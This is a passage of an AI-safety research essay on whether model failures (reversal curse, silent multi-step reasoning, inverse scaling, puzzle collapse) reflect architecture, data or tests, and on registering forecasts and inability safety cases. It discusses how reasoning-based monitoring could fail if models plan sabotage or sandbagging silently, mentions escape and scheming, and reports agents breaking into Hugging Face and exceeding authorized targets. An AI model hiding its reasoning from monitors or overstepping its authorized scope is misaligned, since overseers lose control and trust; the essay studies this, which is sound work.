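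In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversals from near zero to 50% by adding sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This disproved the strong form of a claim several researchers had made, that the reversal curse is a fundamental limit of models that predict text from left to right.

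They also proved that the method works in a one-layer network. A simplified case with one couple shows why. Let f be the strength of the network's link from Alice to her husband Bob, r the link from Bob back to Alice, and s and t the links from each of them to themselves. Among the weights that fit the training data, this kind of training favours those with the smallest value of

√(f² + r² + s² + t² + 2|st − fr|)

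If the data contain only the forward fact, f must be 1 and the expression is smallest when the other three are zero, so the network learns no reverse link. With the extra sentences, s and t must also be 1. The expression is then about 2.24 if r = 0 but only 2 if r = 1, so training favours a reverse link that is not in the data. The simplification leaves out how the network represents "husband" and "wife", and the 50% result shows that the extra sentences only partly fix the failure in a real model.

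### Combining two facts without writing

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can chain facts forwards. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born. They made 693 such sets of facts and included the combined question and its answer in training for 450 of them, so that the models could learn the skill. They used the other 243 to test the models. The models knew the single facts and did well when they could write out the middle step, but they did no better than chance when they couldn't.

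The result is evidence about whether people can monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. If a model can't combine two facts without writing anything down, it should also have to write out the many steps of a harmful plan, where a monitor can read them.

The failure had a plausible architectural explanation, but two results count against it. Information in a transformer passes through the layers once, in order, for each token. If the network stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The models also still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order.

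Balesni and colleagues originally called the failure the "two-hop curse", but their revised paper is more cautious because a further experiment gave the opposite result. They taught Llama 3 8B an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who created the person's favourite language or when it was released, which the model had learned in its original training. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. It knew the creator or release year only about 65% of the time, so it answered roughly a third of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. They concluded that models can combine two facts without writing out the steps, and that an artificial experiment can hide this ability. They recommend testing monitoring directly, by having a model attempt harmful tasks while another model reads its reasoning.

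The failure also depended heavily on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues found a success rate of about 80% when the middle fact was a country and 5% when it was a year. A limit on the number of steps would have affected both kinds of question.

By January 2026 the best models had improved a lot. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Part of Gemini's score came from elicitation. Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question, which gave the model more computation but no information, raised its two-step score from 46% to 60%. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to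 struggle with such questions. One of his tests was the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went further. Subramani tried 24 prompts and put its limit at roughly four or five steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that models could answer questions worth about three minutes of human work without written reasoning, and that this figure had doubled about every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had expected models to exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, and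 the calculation had to include imaginary longer tests on which Astra was assumed to score zero.

Subramani suspects that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once. A fact found late in the first pass could then help retrieve another in the second. Raschka treats reports about the design partly as rumour, and according to Subramani, OpenAI credits the model's greater intelligence instead. Small standard transformers still fail. In *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026), models with 8 billion parameters scored at most about 50% on a very simple two-step question where guessing scores 33%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing after 500 tokens of unrelated text.

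A group that relied on the two-hop failure in late 2024 therefore had little more than a year before the evidence contradicted its assumption. Answering trivia is still quite different from planning sabotage. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes up to three steps, and that escaping from a developer's computers takes many more.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models usually do better, and the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which they do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They received 99 entries, gave awards to 11, and tested models whose training computation differed by a factor of about 100,000. In one winning task, the prompt redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value. In another, the model had to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, and larger models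 more often corrected it. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so mislabelled questions didn't cause the failures.

The premise in question was that better text prediction brings better behaviour, so that developers could expect scale to remove many flaws. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that scale alone may not help on some tasks. They proposed four causes:

- Larger models rely more on sequences they have memorized than on the prompt.
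- Models imitate mistakes that are common in human writing.
- An easier task resembles the real one and distracts the model.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

All four concern the training text or the prompt, so better data or clearer instructions might remove the problem. Wei and colleagues had already tested a larger model, PaLM, and *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell with size and then rose again. With one worked demonstration in the prompt, all eleven trends became either U-shaped or flat. GPT-4 later did well on one of the tasks, Hindsight Neglect. But on a task that tested resistance to instructions planted in the prompt, models improved with size at first and then got worse.

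Those scores come from models of 2023 or earlier, so they don't describe current ones. More recent comparisons show that a newer model can still do worse than an older one on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4 at combining facts silently, and GPT-6 Astra scored below GPT-5.5 on 4 of the 37 tests without written reasoning. These models differ in more than size, so the comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

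### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. They ran each model 25 times at each level of difficulty. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

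Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain difficulty on every puzzle. Near that point the models also began to reason for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. If so, threat models that require long and unfamiliar plans would be much less urgent.

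*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible, that the scoring confused limits on output with limits on reasoning, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The first objection is correct only for some versions of one puzzle, River Crossing. In it, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together. Apple used a boat for three in the larger versions, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

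The output limit also explains only part of the result. If each Hanoi move takes ten tokens to write, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). The models began to fail at 8 disks, which require 255 moves.

Occasional slips may explain more. If a model makes each move correctly with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is

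q^(2ⁿ − 1)

With q = 0.995, the chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 86% for 5 disks, 28% for 8 and 0.6% for 10. A steady error rate of one move in 200 would look like a sudden collapse. It would also explain why Claude once made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10, and why the solution method didn't help. The method doesn't prevent slips. A steady error rate wouldn't explain why the models reasoned for less time, which the *Comment* attributes to the models having some awareness of their own length limits.

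Shojaee and colleagues themselves offer a different explanation for River Crossing. Large versions are probably rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

The thresholds they found apply to models from early 2025. In the tests without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 37% of the problems in a related puzzle, the Tower of London, and GPT-6 Astra solved 70%. Whether such a failure matters for a threat model depends on whether the system would have to carry out thousands of steps without a tool, since a model that can write and run a short program doesn't need to list the moves.

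### Architecture, data or test

A failure to generalize can come from the architecture, the training data or the test, and how long it typically lasts depends on the cause. The table gives the most likely explanation for each of the four failures. The earlier and later results come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

| Failure | Early result | Later result | Likely explanation |
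|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | GPT-3 (2023): 96.7% forwards, 0.1% backwards | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (2026): reverse questions harder to answer, but not in multiple choice | What the training data and objective make the model predict |
| Combining two facts silently | GPT-4o (2024): chance | Gemini 3 Pro (2026): 60%; GPT-6 Astra (2026): four or five steps | Artificial facts in the test; possibly also the one-way order of layers |
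| Inverse scaling | 11 tasks (2023) | Six trends reversed at larger scale | Training data and misleading prompts |
| Apple's puzzles | Near zero beyond a threshold (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026): 70% on a related puzzle | Slips over long sequences, rare examples and some impossible items |

An architectural limit should hold whatever data the model is trained on, but it can disappear in a single release if the developer changes the design. Balesni and colleagues cite a mathematical proof of one such limit, that transformers can solve only a restricted class of problems without writing out their reasoning, but they doubt that it matters much for networks with more than a hundred layers. GPT-6 Astra looked up chains of ten items from its prompt without an error. A proven limit should reassure a safety group only if it rules out the dangerous task.

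A gap in the data lasts until developers have a reason to fill it. The reversal curse has probably lasted because companies still train models mainly to predict the next token, and because written reasoning often avoids the problem. Wang and Sun (2026) overcame it with a different design in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, but few customers would pay for that alone. A flaw in the test can disappear as soon as someone designs a better test, and it was never much evidence about the model.

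### Asking before the result

A group can write down what each explanation predicts before it runs the test. These four checks would have helped with the cases above.

| Check | If the architecture is the cause | If the data are the cause | If the test is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the design and add training text that doesn't contain the answers | The model still fails | It improves | Little changes |
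| Keep the structure of the question and change the subject | It fails on every subject | It does better on common subjects | It fails wherever the flaw occurs |
| Accept another form of answer, such as a choice from a list or a working program | It still fails | It improves somewhat | It succeeds |
| Have a person or a program solve every item | All have solutions | All have solutions | Some don't |

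The last check also covers questions that make no sense. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always produce a valid reverse. For example, every whale is a mammal, but a model that answers "a whale" when asked what a mammal is has learned an invalid reversal.

One check seldom identifies why a model failed. Suppose a group thinks the architecture, the data and the test are equally likely to be at fault, and plans to let the model answer with a program instead of a list of moves. The group thinks the model will then succeed with a probability of 5% if the architecture is at fault, 30% if the data are, and 60% if the test is. If the model still fails, the probabilities become 46% for the architecture, 34% for the data and 20% for the test, so the leading explanation is still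 more likely wrong than right. If the model succeeds, the probability that the architecture is at fault falls to about 5%.

The group should also decide what it will do in each case. If the architecture seems to be the cause, the group can rely on the failure for as long as developers keep that design, and should name the design in its plan. If the data are the cause, it should assume that the next model may not have the problem. In 2024, a group deciding how much to rely on monitoring could have committed to treating the two-hop failure as architectural only if models also failed when one of the facts was natural. Models did not fail in that case in the experiment with programming languages, so the group would not have treated the failure as architectural.

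### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

Each of these failures involves a missing or unreliable skill, whereas goal misgeneralization leaves the skill intact. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right, avoids enemies and collects a coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and got to the end of the level, but it often ran past the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other.

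If the agent had lost its skill instead, it would have run into an enemy on the unfamiliar levels. Its score would have been low in both cases, so testers need to record separately whether the agent got through the level and whether it collected the coin. The difference matters more as systems improve, because a skilled agent can get much further towards the wrong goal than a clumsy one, which soon stops.

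The CoinRun failure came from a gap in the training data that was easy to fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, while a developer training a general assistant may not know which intended and unintended goals have always coincided in the training data.

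Developers now test for something similar in language models. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The CoinRun agent's failure would also have gone unobserved if the researchers had never moved the coin.

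## Registering forecasts that could change a research decision

A group can test why today's models fail, but it also has to plan for models that nobody has built yet, and it can register forecasts about those. A forecast helps the group choose its research if the answer could change what the group does and the question will resolve, meaning that people who disagree about AI can agree on the answer by a stated date.

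Many questions about AI don't resolve cleanly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that the blog's author made in January 2026. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When AI began proving dozens of theorems, the author decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but found on closer inspection that the case was more ambiguous.

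Other questions resolve clearly but miss the event that matters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A safety group that was waiting for a "yes" before preparing for restricted access would still not have started.

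### How to score a crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In spring 2023, 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on the project. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing public and political attention to AI after GPT-4.

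Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the gap. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the Institute had chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, so their failure to change their minds was weaker evidence against the arguments than if they had been superforecasters picked at random. Another replied that the superforecasters in an earlier and broader tournament hadn't been persuaded either.

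The participants also proposed cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. For each one, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe given a "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the chance of catastrophe given a "no", using the fact that the average of the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the participant's current estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

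They then calculated each question's value of information, the amount by which a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" on the crux, the formula is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new belief q and an old belief p:

D(q, p) = q × log₁₀(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q) / (1 − p))

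D is zero if the answer leaves the belief unchanged, and highest if the question would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Dividing D by this maximum gives a percentage, which makes it easier to compare people with very different starting beliefs.

In one example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The question's value is 0.0045 out of a possible 0.217, or about 2%, so most of her uncertainty would remain whatever the answer, even though the changes in her estimate look substantial.

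This score measures changes in belief, and a group choosing research also needs to know whether a change would be large enough to alter its plans. Suppose a group monitors models by reading their reasoning. It will switch to another method if the probability that models can plan sabotage silently reaches 60%, and it now puts that probability at 30%. It could register one of two questions:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" | Share of maximum VOI |
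|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 50% | 20% | 7.6% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 26% | 6.3% |

Question A has the higher score, but the group will keep its present method whatever the answer. Only the answer to question B can make it switch. A group that ranks its questions by information alone could spend a year watching for answers that won't change its decision.

### Which cruxes ranked highest

The table gives each side's leading cruxes, using the median answers. The medians in each row can come from different people, so the two risk figures don't have to average to the group's overall estimate.

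| Side | Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Concerned | Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| Concerned | METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
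| Concerned | Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Sceptics | Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause human extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Sceptics | AI changes the result of an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
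| Sceptics | A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Each side's best question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That question is of little use for planning research because it leaves the judgment to others. If alignment researchers halve their estimates, they will do so because of something they observed, so a group would do better to register that observation.

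The two lists have nothing else in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technology or actual harmful behaviour. Answering one side's questions would therefore do little to persuade the other.

To find questions that would bring the sides together, Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much the two would expect to disagree once the answer was known. The question about METR reduced expected disagreement the most. In the pair with the median result, "Blake" put the risk at 0.2% and "Yael" at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. If METR didn't find them, it would shrink to 19.2. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities,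 so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is about one point, or 5%, smaller than the original gap.

The expected agreement comes mainly from the case where AI fails to show the abilities. The concerned group would then have seen years of progress without them and would worry a little less. Both sides had written down in advance what this capability failure would mean, though they expected it to change their beliefs only slightly.

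### Why capability milestones were weak cruxes

Many familiar milestones scored close to zero. The median person in either group would learn nothing about the risk if AI wrote published review articles and top-ten phone apps, or if the American economy grew by 4% a year. AI that could reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code scored 0.48% for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics.

The main reason is that the two sides already agreed on much about AI's future abilities. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, whether it would develop goals that led to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A coding milestone would provide little evidence on most of these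 questions.

The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect those estimates to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, so most questions about the next few years had to score low for the sceptics.

People may also agree that a milestone matters but disagree about whether it should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Ten of the 22 participants said their estimate would rise if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, eight said it would fall, and four said it would not change. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. METR (2025) describes a similar problem with tests of AI's research ability. Experts still disagree about what the measurements imply, and METR ran a pilot survey with the Institute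 to find out where they differ most.

For milestones that the concerned group expected AI to reach, missing one would have changed the group's estimated chance of catastrophe more than reaching it. The group's median estimate was a 65% chance of bug-free programs by 2030. Its median estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 25% if they arrived by then and 16% if they didn't.

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026 met one of the milestones, which was for AI to be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved Hilbert problems or a Millennium problem. The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. But by their own forecasts, the news should hardly change either group's view. The concerned group's median was 20% with such a proof and 24% without one, and the sceptics' was 0.12% with one and 0.10% without.

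Another question may be close to resolving. The concerned group gave a 33% chance, and the sceptics 19%, that by 2030 an AI system would forecast more accurately than the median of a team of ten superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which employs the Superforecasters and has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models haven't equalled them in its client work, although it admits that the sample is small. A tie also wouldn't be enough, because the original question asked for AI to be better than the human team.

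Asking experts what would change their minds can produce more informative forecasting questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who named plausible events that would substantially change their estimates of AI risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate how informative a selection of them was. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best interview question, about AI causing many deaths and governments responding badly, scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best website question. With only eight raters, the exact ratio means little, but the method is easy to copy. A research group can start with the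 decision, ask its members what would make them choose differently, and then write the question.

A weak crux for the risk of catastrophe can be a strong one for a particular project. Whether AI can write long programs without bugs hardly affects most people's estimates of that risk for 2100, but it matters a great deal to the threat model in which a company hands its safety research to AI. A group that registers questions about the premises of its own work can expect its estimates to change more than the participants' did, because fewer steps separate the observation from the claim.

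### Accurate forecasters and long-run risk

If near-term questions can't settle the dispute directly, they might show whose judgment to trust. The Institute had tested this idea in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

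| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on the progress of similar models, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result would.

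Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, so a research group should collect several independent forecasts and use the median.

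The Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate quarter didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates for 2100 than the least accurate. This result is early, because few questions have resolved and many of them weren't about AI. The next set resolves in 2030. For now, someone's success at predicting benchmarks or the olympiad result is a poor reason to adopt their probability of catastrophe or their whole threat model.

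A forecasting record is more useful for judging the premises that its questions tested. Someone whose forecasts of AI benchmark scores were consistently too low should expect faster progress and give less weight to plans that assume advanced AI is far off. They can do this without changing their view of whether advanced AI will have bad aims.

### What a standing panel adds

A forecast made once can go out of date before it resolves. The Institute therefore set up a panel of 339 experts who make new predictions every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

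Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey round in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would be 33% at the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed. Aigazine reports that the experts gave a 20% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030.

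The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a spring 2026 survey in which the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. A plan due for review when the horizon reached three hours would have needed its review in May.

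Forecasters sometimes expect too much. Many expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% by the end of 2025, since scores often climb quickly once a test is mostly solved. Scores reached only about 80%, although models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A group therefore can't correct for past surprises by doubling every forecast.

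The experts' long-term views changed much less than their surprises might suggest. Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

But the panel's results show that capabilities can greatly affect estimates of catastrophe when a question covers enough of them. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compared a slow world, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, with a fast one, where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. It defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the fast one.

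Suppose someone with these estimates gave the fast world a 25% chance and the slow one 75%. Learning which was true would have about 8% of the maximum value of information, several times as much as either side's best question resolving by 2030 in the adversarial collaboration. The comparison is rough, because the people and the definition of catastrophe differed and the example leaves out worlds in between. Still, it suggests that a single milestone scores badly partly because it is weak evidence of which world we are in. A group could combine several milestones in advance and act only if most of them arrive or most fail.

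Broad scenarios are harder to resolve, however. The experts were asked what share of the panel would later choose the rapid-progress scenario as the closest match to reality. Aigazine reports their answer, 23%, as the odds of rapid AI progress by 2030. But someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario would give the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. After critics pointed this out, the Institute reworded its report. Respondents also had only three scenarios to choose from, so a panelist who thought none would fit still had to pick one.

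### Predictions by alignment researchers

Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, looked for a near-term question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano expected AI progress to be fairly smooth, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In February 2022 Christiano published their forecasts on whether AI would be capable of an olympiad gold by 2025. He gave at most an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Yudkowsky's view did better when AI achieved the gold in July 2025, but a likelihood ratio of 2 is weak evidence in a dispute this large. Christiano had said in advance that a win would count as only one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

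Christiano had also written that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He gave a gold only an 8% chance, so a failure would have changed his views very little. His 25% would have fallen to (25 − 0.08 × 40) / 0.92, or about 24%. His forecast is one of the clearest registered in the field, because it gives the interpretation as well as the probability. But he didn't say how the result would change his research. He could have added, for example, that after a gold he would move a certain share of his time to methods that work at short notice.

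In late 2025 another safety researcher published an essay on why reasoning models had made them less worried about scheming, in which an AI performs well in training to protect its own long-term goals. In 2022 they had guessed that the first AI able to speed up alignment research tenfold would have about a 25% chance of scheming, and in the essay they lowered that to 15%. The essay includes six predictions, with probabilities between 50% and 90%, and most of the predictions describe an experiment someone could run. For example, the author gave an 80% chance that someone could rewrite a current model's written reasoning in plain language about every thousand steps and the model would still perform well.

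The author separated confidence in each experiment's result from confidence in the claim it was meant to test, since an experiment can fail for unrelated reasons. This makes a disappointing result easier to interpret, but also easier to explain away. The essay doesn't say how much the 15% would change if a prediction failed, or which research should change as a result.

The sixth prediction shows how a forecast can resolve without settling a decision. The author gave a 70% chance that three older models would understand the topics in at least 99% of the reasoning written by ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. A critic who had studied OpenAI's models offered to bet against this, and also objected that knowing the topic wasn't enough, because a model sabotaging a research project would naturally be writing about that project. The author agreed that the prediction might be weaker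 than they wanted, but suggested that a monitor built on an older model would still catch the clearest cases of sabotage. A group that depends on reading models' reasoning should register the claim about the monitor instead, and say how many missed cases would make it change methods. It should also not limit the forecast to "regular" transformers, because if GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, as some suspect, that wording might leave out one of the models that matter most.

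"Emergent Misalignment" (February 2025) reports that GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code without telling the user, gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed other safety researchers. They showed them a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results very surprising.

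The survey was an easy way to guard against hindsight bias, because nobody could later say that everyone had expected the result. But it measured surprise, not what respondents would work on if the result were true. One more question could have covered that: "If this happened, would you change your next project, and to what?" The answers might have shown which results deserved a careful experiment first. They would also have shown whether the researchers who called the result surprising did anything differently once they saw it.

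### When rival threat models predict the same near future

One objection is that forecasts won't help with the most important disagreements. A researcher who expects advanced AI to take control from people and one who expects it to go well may both predict that AI will become more general, more independent and better at research over the next five years. If they give every observable event the same probability, every likelihood ratio is 1 and nothing they see will bring their views closer together.

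In a 2023 online debate, a critic of the most pessimistic researchers argued that a theory of intelligence good enough to support 99% confidence in disaster should also make some unusual predictions about the years before it. Similarly, someone who predicts an asteroid strike should be able to point to the asteroid. The critic took the lack of such predictions as a reason to distrust these researchers.

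A defender replied that worried researchers had made such predictions. Years earlier they had said that general AI might arrive within decades, that it would act as an agent and not just a tool, and that companies would sacrifice safety in a race to build it. Many people had disagreed. This counts in the researchers' favour against people who thought advanced AI was impossible or very distant, but much less against people who also expected advanced AI and thought it would be safe. Other commenters noted that the futurists Moravec and Kurzweil had forecast much of this earlier.

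The defender's better reply was that the problem is symmetric. If the pessimist makes no prediction that the optimist rejects, the optimist makes none that the pessimist rejects, so neither can refute the other on these grounds. They can still examine each other's assumptions and arguments. The reply is right, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence on either side. If the evidence so far fits both theories equally well, that confidence has to come from the arguments, and long arguments about the future often contain a mistake nobody has noticed.

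Others in the debate argued that even a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, with no quick way to learn more, justifies strong precautions. That is a reason to work on the problem, but a safety group can't use it to choose which threat model to work on, because two routes to disaster could each have a 5% chance and need entirely different research.

Forecasts about how models behave, and about whether safety methods work, are more likely to distinguish between rival threat models than forecasts about benchmark scores. For example, the researchers who disagreed about scheming both expected more capable models, but they differed over what those models would write during training. Observations that each slightly favor one theory can also add up to strong evidence. If each observation is 1.2 times as likely under one theory as under its rival, 13 independent observations turn even odds into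 better than 10 to 1. Observations of the same model are seldom independent, so a group would need to choose ones with different causes.

A group can also create conditions in which the theories predict different results. Two researchers who expect the same behaviour from ordinary models may disagree about whether scheming will survive in a model deliberately trained to scheme and then trained to be honest. They can run that experiment this year, and before they start, each can write down which project they will give up if the other is right.

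## Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm, and saying when the argument expires

A company deciding whether to release a model has to rely on the tests it has already run. If the model failed tests of dangerous capabilities, the company may conclude that releasing it is safe. A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, which claims that a model is not capable enough to cause a particular harm.

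In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would have passed these tests.
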